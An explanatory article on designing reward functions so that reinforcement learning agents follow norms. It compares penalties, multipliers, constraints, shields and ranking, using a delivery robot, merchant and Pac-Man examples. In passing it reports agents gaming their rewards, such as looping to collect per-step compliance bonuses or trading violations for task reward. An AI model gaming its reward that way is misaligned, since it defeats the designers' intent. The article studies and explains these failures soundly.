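# Adding, multiplying or ranking: ways to build norm compliance into a reinforcement learning agent's reward

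## Rewards, norms and one example used throughout

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers have used it to play Go, control traffic lights, drive cars and plan treatment for chronic illness. The designer writes a reward function that scores the agent's results, rather than instructions for each situation, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the task of writing this function reward specification and warns that a poor specification can produce behaviour nobody expected or intended.

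Most tasks come with rules about how to do them. A delivery robot has to bring parcels to doors and stay off other people's lawns. If the reward function counts only parcels, nothing in it discourages the robot from taking a shortcut across a lawn. Rules of this kind are norms, and researchers have proposed several ways to make a learning agent follow them: subtracting from the reward, scaling it, capping violations, blocking actions, or ranking the rules above the task. These methods do not all teach the agent the same behaviour.

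### States, returns and Q-values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states; a set of actions A(x) open to the agent in each state x; the probability P(x, a, x′) that action a in state x leads to state x′; and a reward function R(x, a). (Many authors write s for a state, but s below stands for the compliance score.) For a delivery robot, a state might hold its position, its battery charge and the parcels on board. An action's outcome can be uncertain. In a small example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), one action moves the agent to a new state 5% of the time and leaves it in place the other 95%.

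"Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the state must include anything in the past that still matters. For example, a norm may require a robot to return a key by noon if it borrowed the key. If the state doesn't record whether it did, the agent cannot learn to tell the two cases apart.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies are randomised and give each action a probability. R is the task reward: it pays for the job and leaves norms out. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted:

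G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives now, 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Discounting shrinks punishments as much as rewards, so a penalty of 10 that arrives ten steps after the offence counts as only about 3.5 when the agent chooses its action.

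The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(x, a) = E[G, given that the agent starts in x and takes a]

Once an agent has the Q-values of the best policy it needs no further planning, since the action with the highest Q-value in each state is a best one. Usually the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate Q-values from experience. The most common method in the work on norms is Q-learning, which corrects the estimate after every step from x to x′:

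Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α · (R(x, a) + γ · max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a))

The bracket is the difference between the new evidence (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′) and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. To discover good actions, the agent must sometimes try ones that look inferior. A common method is to pick a random action with a small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. An agent that learns a norm purely from rewards will therefore occasionally break it in training, because it learns the penalty for the forbidden action by trying it.

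### What makes a rule a norm

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) defines a norm as a rule with a trigger and a target. The rule can come from law, morality or custom. The obligation O(A | B) means that the target A is obligatory whenever the trigger B holds. For example, one must lock the door when it is night. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Unlike obligations and prohibitions, a permission cannot be violated, since a person who may enter a room is free to stay outside. Permissions matter mostly as exceptions to other norms.

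A wall can also keep a robot off a lawn, but it isn't a norm, because the robot can't violate it. Whatever is necessary is true, but something can be obligatory without happening. *Deontic Logic* (2006), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introduction to the logic of obligation, states, "Obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen". This leads directly to Neufeld's definition of a violation, in which something is obligatory but is not the case.

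Researchers who study groups of interacting agents make the same distinction between two ways of securing compliance. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes regimented enforcement, which prevents violations, from regulated enforcement, which leaves them possible but attaches consequences such as sanctions. *Governing Governance* (2017) objects to regimentation because designers cannot always prevent violations and because some circumstances justify breaking the norm, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. The second objection is a good argument against a crude speed limiter but a weaker one against a device that can recognise emergencies.

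Exceptions complicate the counting of violations. Suppose a norm forbids speeding and a permission lifts the ban for ambulances on call. On Alcaraz's definitions the permission defeats the norm, so the speeding ambulance commits no violation even though it does not do what the norm prescribes. Alcaraz also describes a rival reading, on which the obligation stands and the ambulance, in a less than ideal world, commits one violation. The same drive counts as zero or one, and a designer has to settle which before attaching any reward to the number. (An agent may also bring about an exception on purpose, a form of norm avoidance.)

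Unlike physical limits, norms can also regulate what happens after a violation. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you ought to keep your promise to see a friend, but if you break it, you ought to apologise. Logicians call the duty to apologise a contrary-to-duty obligation. Another example, which Neufeld takes from the literature, is that you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently.

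Neufeld splits such duties into two kinds, and the distinction affects how violations are counted. Compensatory duties make up for the breach, so in theory an agent could break the main norm any number of times if it compensated each time. Sub-ideal duties only limit the damage. For example, a robot might be required to stay off the lawn and, if it does drive there, to go slowly. Crossing slowly is then one violation, and crossing fast is two. If the second duty were instead to repair the turf, and the designer regarded repair as full compensation, a robot that crossed and repaired the turf would have no outstanding violation.

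Norms can conflict. Neufeld uses the term "normative deadlock" for a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm, and proposes choosing the action with the fewest violations, which requires a way to count them.

### From behaviour to a number

Learning algorithms work on numbers, so a component called the compliance judge has to score the agent's conduct numerically. The judge may be a hand-written rule, a logic program, a trained classifier or a language model.

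A logic-based judge starts from facts about the state and the action, often given as labels attached to states. It also needs a second type of norm, called constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. In Neufeld's example, a hospital prohibits violating patient privacy. Opening file X breaks this prohibition only if the system also contains the norm that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. Neufeld's own judge, the "normative supervisor", translates the facts and norms into a logic in which further information can overturn a conclusion, and passes them to a theorem prover. The violation count, c, is the number of statements that the prover finds to be both obligatory and false.

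*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) counts violations differently. For each norm, it specifies the pattern of events that breaks the norm; for O(A | B), the pattern is that at some point B holds and A does not. It converts this pattern into an automaton, a machine that changes its internal state as events arrive. When the automaton is about to enter its final state, the judge records a violation and sends the automaton back to an earlier state so that it can detect the next one. The automaton's state becomes part of the MDP's state, which gives the agent the memory it needs for norms with deadlines, such as the one about the borrowed key.

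Other judges return a degree of compliance. In AJAR, an earlier framework that Alcaraz describes, each judge has a set of arguments about one moral value, some of which attack others. After every action, the judge works out which arguments apply and survive the attacks. One way to compute its score is to divide the number of surviving arguments for the action by the number of surviving arguments for or against it. If three arguments for the action and one against it survive, the score is 0.75. If none survive on either side, the score is 0.5.

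AJAR leaves the designer to decide how to combine this score with the task reward. The ½ would be a poor choice for multiplication, since it would halve the agent's task reward on a day when no moral question arose. A compliance score s meant to multiply the task reward should be 1 for full compliance, including when no norm applies, and 0 for a clear violation. Alcaraz's more basic reservation is that such scores let an agent trade compliance against performance, which may be acceptable for moral values but fits badly with norms that are meant to bind.

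To convert a violation count c into a score s, the designer picks a violation factor m below 1 and sets s = m^c. With m = 0.5, no violations give a score of 1, one gives 0.5 and three give 0.125.

### Five ways to use the judge's output

In the formulas below, E is the expected value under a policy, G is the return from the task reward alone, and c is the number of violations in a step or, inside E, in a whole episode.

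- A penalty takes a fixed amount, the penalty weight λ, off the reward for every violation: R − λc.
- A multiplier scales the task reward by the compliance score: s × R, where s = m^c if the judge counts violations.
- A constraint admits only policies whose expected violations stay within a violation budget d, and looks for the best earner among them: maximise E[G] subject to E[c] ≤ d.
- A shield removes or replaces forbidden actions before the agent carries them out, so that the agent acts only within the set {a in A(x) : c(x, a) = 0}.
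- A lexicographic objective ranks compliance above the task: first minimise E[c], then maximise E[G] among the policies that tie.

Actual systems elaborate on these. Neufeld and colleagues, for instance, give each norm its own penalty weight. The families also differ in what they change. Penalties and multipliers change the number the agent learns from. Constraints and lexicographic objectives keep earnings and violations as separate quantities and change the definition of the best policy. A shield changes the set of available actions, which makes it a form of regimentation.

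### The delivery robot

Every morning a delivery robot chooses one of four plans. It can stay at home, take the road, save time by cutting across a forbidden lawn, or save even more time by going through a forbidden courtyard.

| Plan | Task reward R | Violations c |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 10 | 0 |
| Lawn | 14 | 1 |
| Courtyard | 24 | 3 |

The three violations in the courtyard could be three breaches of one norm or one breach of each of three norms; the arithmetic is the same. Each day is a complete episode with one decision, so there are no later rewards to discount, and the Q-value of each plan is its reward.

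Suppose the robot learns by Q-learning with α = 0.1 and starts with every estimate at zero. Its first trip through the courtyard raises the estimate for that plan to 2.4, its second raises it to 4.56, and further trips move it toward 24. The estimates for the other plans approach 0, 10 and 14 in the same way. With no norm term in the reward, the courtyard is the best plan, and the robot correctly learns to choose it. It therefore commits three violations a day, although the road would earn it 10 with no violations.

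In the table, staying home and taking the road are equally compliant, so a method based only on violations could not distinguish a useful robot from an idle one. The courtyard is the worst offence, but it adds more reward per violation than the lawn. It earns 14 more than the road for three violations, or about 4.67 each, while the lawn earns 4 more for one.

The example leaves out much that makes real cases hard, including long sequences of decisions, uncertain outcomes and miscounts by the judge. This makes it easier to see the incentive that each method creates by itself. We will apply all five methods to these same four plans to see whether each one moves the robot out of the courtyard and, if so, where to.

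## Adding a penalty for violations

The simplest way to build a norm into the reward is to charge the agent the penalty weight λ for each violation:

R′(x, a) = R(x, a) − λ · c(x, a)

The agent still receives one number per step, so any standard learning algorithm can train it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. But they grant that penalties are easy to implement, fit into ordinary training code and add very little computation to each training step.

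### The penalty as a price

Over an episode, the penalised return is G − λC, where C is the number of violations, discounted in the same way as the rewards. Suppose a compliant policy earns G₀, and another policy earns G₁ but commits C violations. The agent prefers the second policy when G₁ − λC > G₀, which rearranges to

(G₁ − G₀) / C > λ

The left side is the extra task reward per violation. The agent breaks the norm when this exceeds λ and complies when it falls short. The penalty is the only part of the reward that favours compliance, so if customers start paying extra for fast delivery and a shortcut across a lawn becomes worth more than λ, retraining on the new rewards will teach the robot to take it.

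The λ needed also depends on timing, because discounting shrinks delayed penalties. When γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives ten steps after the gain needs a λ nearly three times as high to have the same effect as an immediate one.

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they incur for doing something forbidden. According to a summary in the journal *Regulation* (May/June 1985), people weigh a price against the benefit, so a small change in the price changes what many of them do. A typical sanction is more than large enough to deter most people, so they respond much less to moderate changes in the punishment than to where the law draws the line. Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know which behaviour they want but cannot measure the harm of each act, and prices when they can measure the harm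 but do not know which behaviour they want.

Most norms for robots fit the first description. For example, the owner wants the robot off the lawn, and nobody has worked out how much harm a crossing does. To make R − λc act as a sanction, the designer has to set λ well above anything the agent could gain from a violation, which requires a rough idea of how much that is.

### The delivery robot under a penalty

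With a penalty, the delivery robot's four plans are worth 0 (stay home), 10 (road), 14 − λ (lawn) and 24 − 3λ (courtyard).

| λ | Stay home | Road | Lawn | Courtyard | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 24 | Courtyard |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 | Courtyard |
| 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Courtyard |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Road |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | −36 | −126 | Road |

The robot goes through the courtyard when λ is below 4.67, the courtyard's extra reward per violation, and takes the road when λ is above it. Above 4.67, the robot behaves the same whether λ is 5 or 5,000. It never stays at home, because the road also involves no violations and earns 10. In this example, any λ above 4.67 fully satisfies a designer who wants a working robot that commits no violations.

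No value of λ makes the robot cross the lawn. The lawn is at least as good as the road only if 14 − λ ≥ 10, which means λ is at most 4. It is at least as good as the courtyard only if 14 − λ ≥ 24 − 3λ, which means λ is at least 5. As the designer raises the penalty, the robot therefore goes from three violations a day straight to none. A designer who would accept one violation a day for the extra earnings cannot get that behavior by adjusting λ.

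### Why no penalty reaches the lawn

The reason is easiest to see on a graph. With violations on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis, the road is the point (0, 10), the lawn (1, 14) and the courtyard (3, 24). Plans that are equally good under a penalty λ lie on a straight line with slope λ, since each extra violation must come with λ more reward to offset the penalty. The best plan is on the highest such line that passes through any of the points. At one violation, the straight line from the road to the courtyard has a height of 14.67, and the lawn is just below it, at 14. For any λ, therefore, at least one of the other two plans is on a higher line than the lawn. If the lawn's task reward were 16 instead, it would be above the line from the road to the courtyard, and the robot would choose it for any λ between 4 and 6.

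*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The convex hull contains only the policies that are best for some set of weights. Among the robot's four plans, the lawn plan is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull.

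Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of the same failure. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit. If a designer instead minimises cos x + λ sin x, no value of λ gives this solution. Every λ below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every λ above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives cos x its largest value.

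Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, observed this effect in trained agents. In their game, a submarine looks for treasure, more distant treasures are worth more, and the agent loses a point for every step. The game has ten optimal compromises between treasure and time, and in the version they chose, these form a front that bends inward, as in the lawn example. They trained Q-learning agents with 11 different weightings of the two goals. Across all 11, the agents found only two of the ten compromises, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of many compromises at once, found nine.

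Missing the lawn may matter less if the robot can mix routes. A robot that takes the road on two days out of three and the courtyard on the third also averages one violation a day, and it earns 14.67 a day instead of 14. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves more generally that weighted sums can find every policy on the (weak) Pareto front once policies may be random. But this mixture is optimal only at exactly λ = 14/3, where the road alone and the courtyard alone are just as good, so the reward doesn't steer a learning algorithm towards the right proportions. The people affected may also care about more than the average, since three violations every third day may be worse than one small violation every day.

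### Shifts and scale

The robot's choice depends only on differences in value between plans, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. With λ = 5 and a bonus of 100 for every plan, the values are 100, 110, 109 and 109, and the road is still best. A bonus for every step, however, can change the choice if the agent can influence how many steps it takes.

Multiplying the earnings can change the robot's choice. Suppose the company pays ten times as much for every delivery and leaves λ at 5. The road is then worth 100, the lawn 140 − 5 = 135 and the courtyard 240 − 15 = 225. The robot moves from the road to the courtyard, although neither the norm nor the penalty has changed. Recording the same earnings in a smaller currency unit would have the same effect. To keep the robot on the road, the designer would have to raise λ above 46.67.

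*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found the same dependence by varying the cost. When the researchers reduced the agent's cost for falling into a hole, they needed a larger penalty parameter to get similar behaviour. They concluded that the parameter should depend on the scale of the reward and the cost. For the same reason, Ramirez and colleagues warn that a coefficient that works for one task may fail on another.

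### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), combined penalties with the violation-detecting automata described earlier. They call the result a normative restraining bolt, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

The designer begins by describing each violation as a formula in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a logic for statements about finite sequences of events. It adds operators such as "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and" and "not". For an ordinary obligation O(A | B), the formula is "eventually, B holds and A does not". Obligations with deadlines need other formulas:

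- A maintenance obligation requires A to stay true from a trigger B until a deadline D. The agent violates it if, after B, A fails before D arrives.
- An achievement obligation requires A to happen at least once between B and D. The agent violates it if, after B, A stays false until D.

A program then translates each formula into an automaton. Take the robot that must return a borrowed key by noon. Its automaton could have the states "no key out", "key out" and "violated". Borrowing the key moves it from the first state to the second, and returning the key moves it back. If noon arrives while the automaton is in "key out", it reaches "violated", and the reward function subtracts the penalty weight for that norm. With several norms, each has its own automaton and its own weight λᵢ, and the reward in each step is

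R′ = R − (the sum of λᵢ over all norms violated in that step)

After a missed deadline or a breach of an ordinary obligation, the bolt resets the automaton to its initial state, so the agent receives only one penalty. After a breach of a maintenance obligation, the bolt moves the automaton back only one state. The obligation is still in force, and the agent receives another penalty at every step in which it continues the breach.

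A permission cancels a penalty. For example, suppose a norm forbids cutting wood, with a penalty of 100, but a permission allows it for a merchant who has no wood yet. A second formula detects the permitted case and adds 100 back to the reward.

Separate penalties also help with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty has been broken. For example, a robot should stay off the lawn, but if it is on the lawn, it should drive slowly. If a single formula required both, driving onto the lawn would violate it, and the robot would then have no reason to slow down. With two formulas, the robot can still avoid the second penalty by driving slowly.

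### Why the bolts do not pay for compliance

The original restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 for safety rules, rewarded the agent for satisfying a formula. This works badly for conditional norms. The formula "whenever B holds, A holds" is true as long as B is false, so the agent collects the reward at every step where the norm doesn't apply. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents in their experiments get stuck in cycles, prolonging the run to collect more of these rewards.

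They work through a small case. A merchant standing in a dangerous area can collect ore from a rock and wood from a tree and carry them to a market. Each resource pays 50 when the merchant collects it and 100 when it is unloaded at the market. A norm forbids taking the wood, and the merchant receives r for every step that doesn't violate it. With γ = 0.9, two conditions have to hold:

- To make leaving the wood better than taking it, r must exceed 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.14.
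- To make going to market better than loitering in the dangerous area, r must be below about 59.99. Loitering lasts for 15 failed attempts to escape, after which the merchant loses 50 points.

No r satisfies both. The first number is again the reward the agent gets from a violation, 50 for collecting the wood plus 100 for selling it six steps later.

The second condition comes from a bonus per step. Paying r for every step without a violation amounts to paying r for every step and taking it back after a violation. If c is 0 or 1 in each step, then

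R + r(1 − c) = R − rc + r

The term −rc is an ordinary penalty, and the final r rewards the merchant for making the episode longer. Without that final r, loitering earns nothing and loses 50 points at the end, so going to market is better whatever the penalty. Every λ above 103.14 then gives the behaviour the designer wants.

A related problem is that when rewards and penalties for separate norms are added together, the reward for following one norm can offset the penalty for breaking another. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, trained a simulated robot to pick up an item in a shop, pay for it and, in a harder version, leave by the door afterwards. They warn that with fixed rewards and penalties for each norm, an agent may break one rule about the order of events, still collect the rewards for the others, and get stuck in that habit.

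### The merchant experiments

The 2024 paper tested normative restraining bolts on a larger map with trees, rocks and two dangerous areas where bandits attack. When attacked, the merchant can fight, give up its goods by unloading them, or try to escape, which always fails. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits. The researchers then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

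In the "pacifist" set, the penalty was 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload during an attack. The merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second, giving up some resources. Without the reset, the automaton would have stayed in its "violated" state after the first area, and entering the second would have added no penalty.

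In the "environmentally friendly" set, extracting wood carried a penalty of 100, which was cancelled if the merchant had no wood. The merchant extracted wood once. In the third set, failing to reach the market before sundown carried a penalty of 50, and the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route.

All three policies are the intended ones, but the researchers found the weights by trial and error. A year later, Neufeld and colleagues used a ranking to compute the smallest sufficient weights for the two pacifist norms, 2.9 and 67.7, so the hand-picked penalties were about 1.7 times as large as necessary. The pacifist result also depended partly on the environment, which the researchers had configured so that the merchant had to keep moving toward the market. In the later work, a merchant that was free to turn around and subject only to the ban on dangerous areas circled near its home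 until time ran out, because every route to the market went through a dangerous area and it could comply only by not arriving.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

The merchant's Q-values fit in a table, but larger problems need neural networks. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines restraining bolts with two common methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of storing them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs the policy directly, and it limits how far each update can change the policy. In both cases, the network receives the state of the game and the states of the automata.

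The game was a small version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for every step. He loses 500 points if a ghost catches him, but after eating a power pellet he can eat ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The "vegetarian" version permits eating the blue one. A "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost of either colour before the score reaches 100, which conflicts with the vegan norm.

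The researchers chose the penalties by running 100 search trials for each set of norms, with weights between 50 and 5,000. They then trained 20 new policies with the selected weights and tested each one for 10,000 games. The table shows averages per game.

| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten against the vegan norm | Games that broke the hungry norm | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
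| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |

(In the first two rows, the violations are those that agents trained without norms would have committed.)

For the vegan norm alone, the penalty almost eliminated violations, and the agents won more games than before. Their scores fell by more than 600 points, mostly because following the norm means giving up the points for eating ghosts, and 3.7 ghosts at 200 points each are worth about 740.

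The search settled on a vegan penalty of 1,637, roughly eight times what a ghost is worth. A penalty near 200 should be enough to deter an agent with a perfectly optimised policy, but these networks learn only approximately. A heavy penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid touching a frightened ghost by accident. A learned system will therefore probably need a larger λ than the reward for a violation alone would suggest.

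PPO handled the conflict between the hungry and vegan norms sensibly. It ate about one ghost per game, enough to satisfy the hungry norm, which the researchers had given priority. DQN failed badly with the same penalties, winning only 18% of its games. Its averages imply that it broke neither norm in about half of its games, which is possible only if the score stays below 100 throughout the game. It is unclear from the averages whether the network learned to hold its score down or failed to learn the game.

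The researchers also trained DQN on images of the game. It learned the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game, but training failed for the sets in which hungry and vegan conflict. They attribute this failure to the punishment for not eating a ghost arriving only when the score reaches 100, which makes it hard for the network to connect the punishment to the earlier missed chances.

### Choosing the penalty weight

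DQN's collapse also shows how poorly penalties can transfer between learning algorithms. The search had found those weights using PPO, but DQN learned a losing policy with them in the same game and with the same norms. Penalties for several norms also interact. In the search, too high a vegan penalty led to more violations of the hungry norm.

Searching for a weight takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs a full training run, and often several. In the Pac-Man study, each trial averaged results over five policies, and training a policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. At that rate, 100 trials take around 2,500 core-hours for one set of norms.

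Ramirez and colleagues report similar difficulties outside reinforcement learning. To train a neural network in which at least half the parameters were zero, a step-by-step search needed seven training runs to find a suitable coefficient. In another task, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They note that a finer search might have found a value in the gap. (Other methods adjust the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance.)

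An enormous λ would avoid these problems in the robot's table, where the road is perfectly safe, but it can stop the robot from working if accidents are possible. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of accidentally clipping a lawn whenever it takes the road. Taking the road is then worth 10 − 0.02λ and staying at home is worth 0, so the robot stays at home when λ is above 500. The useful range of λ runs from about 4.7 to 500, and it narrows as accidents become more likely or legitimate deliveries earn less reward.

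That range can be empty in practice. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on SafeLife, a set of grid-based tasks that an agent should complete without disturbing other patterns on the grid. The penalty was for side effects rather than norm violations, but it entered the reward in the same way. When the task was to remove patterns, small penalties hardly affected behaviour. Above a weight of about 0.35, task performance fell quickly, and side effects dropped to nearly zero only after that. No setting in between gave both good performance and safety. When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent scored worse on combined performance and safety than an agent that did nothing. In a navigation task, larger penalties reduced the damage, but no setting led the agent to choose the route where its disturbances would have disappeared.

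These agents had trouble learning behaviour that was both safe and useful, and changing λ could not solve this problem. Large penalties can even make learning harder. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, warns that large penalty coefficients can make the training signal noisier and the resulting behaviour overly cautious.

Ramirez and colleagues have another objection, which would remain even if tuning took no effort. A rule such as "no more than one violation a day" is a public commitment that anyone can check, whereas a penalty weight of 4.5 doesn't commit the designer to any particular number of violations. Lowering the weight to 4 can pass for routine tuning even when it relaxes the norm. They accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. By that test, R − λc suits a company that would prefer its robot to keep off the grass but would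 accept a crossing for a good enough reason. If the lawn is off limits, the designer has to find a λ large enough that no shortcut is worth the penalty, and check it again whenever the task reward changes.

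## Added rewards that do not change the best policy

A penalty is useful only if it changes which policy is best. Designers also add rewards to help the agent learn its original task faster, which researchers call reward shaping. A robot that receives a reward of 10 only when it makes a delivery may wander for a long time before it receives anything, so a designer might give it small rewards for getting closer to the door. But the robot may learn to collect the small rewards instead of delivering the parcel.

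Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of added rewards that never change which policy is best. A norm term from this class therefore can never make an agent comply when violating the norm earns more of the original reward.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. For the delivery robot, Φ might be minus the distance to the door. Whenever the agent moves from state x to state x′, it receives the task reward plus the discounted change in potential:

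R′ = R + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

The theorem states that R′ and R have exactly the same optimal policies, whatever Φ is and however the environment behaves.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of three steps, discounting each one:

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)]

The potential of x₁ appears twice, once as +γΦ(x₁) and once as −γΦ(x₁), and so does that of x₂. Both cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(x₃) − Φ(x₀). In an episode of T steps, the same cancellation gives the formula in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022):

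G′ = G + γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the last term is the same for every policy. If the middle term vanishes, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The middle term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to make this term vanish by setting Φ to zero in every terminal state.

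Q-values shift in the same way. For any policy, the new Q-value of an action is the old one minus Φ(x), as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The Q-values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, so the best action stays best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theorem to agents that also lose reward for straying from a reference policy.

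### Terminal states

The condition on terminal states is easy to overlook. It is needed because potential-based shaping subtracts on each step the potential it added on the step before, and when an episode ends there is no next step on which to subtract it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the condition also applies to episodes that training software cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

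Suppose that, for the delivery robot, ending the day without violations has a potential of 20, while the start and every other ending have a potential of 0. With γ = 1, staying home is now worth 20, the road 30, the lawn 14 and the courtyard 24, so the robot switches to the road. The designer has in effect added a bonus of 20 for a clean day, which the robot keeps, even though the formula looks potential-based.

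*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the condition by leaving terminal states with non-zero potentials. This gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

### Why a norm term has to break the conditions

A designer might try to satisfy the theorem and still deter violations by having the state record how many the robot has committed. Φ would be −100 times that number, and zero at the end of the episode, as the theorem requires. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot commits a violation on the first step of a three-step episode.

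- On the first step, the potential falls from 0 to −100 and the robot receives 0.9 × (−100) = −90.
- On the second, the potential stays at −100 and the robot receives −90 + 100 = 10.
- On the third, the episode ends, the potential returns to 0 and the robot receives 100.

Discounted to the start, these add up to −90 + 9 + 81 = 0. The robot is penalized for the violation, but the later rewards are large enough to cancel the penalty even after discounting. The penalty might deter a short-sighted learner for a while, but it doesn't change the best policy.

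The same is true of any other Φ that meets the conditions. If the start of the robot's day has a potential of 5, the four plans are worth −5, 5, 9 and 19, and the courtyard still beats the road by 14. To work, a norm term has to change the ranking, so it has to break the theorem's conditions. The ordinary penalty −λc does so because no later reward cancels it. Müller and Kudenko similarly argue that if the original reward gives no reason to finish at the goal rather than elsewhere, potential-based shaping cannot supply one.

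However, a penalty that breaks the conditions does not necessarily change the best policy. The penalty with λ = 1 isn't potential-based either, and the robot still goes through the courtyard. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, only potential-based terms are guaranteed to preserve the best policy for every environment and task reward. Other terms may still preserve it in a particular environment.

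Norms are often about actions rather than states, so a designer might want Φ to depend on the action too, but the guarantee does not carry over automatically. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way in 2015 to turn any reward into a potential over states, actions and time, and Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group instead shrank the added reward during training until it no longer mattered. This is sensible when the reward is a hint about the task, but if it encodes a norm, the agent would finish training with no reason to comply.

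### What potentials can do for norms

Potential-based terms can still help an agent learn a norm that something else enforces. For example, the robot that has to return a borrowed key by noon is penalised for keeping it only at noon, perhaps hundreds of steps after it should have turned round. The designer can keep this penalty and add a potential equal to minus the distance to the key hook while the robot has the key. The robot then gets an immediate signal for each step towards or away from the hook, and its best policy is still the best one for R − λc. Such a signal might have helped the Pac-Man agents that failed to connect a late punishment with earlier missed chances.

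*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that adding a term based on a potential Φ to a Q-learning agent's reward has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with Φ(x) as its Q-value for every action in state x. Experience eventually overwrites this initial guess, which also explains why Φ has no effect on the final policy. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for tables of Q-values and for agents that choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, but may fail with neural networks.

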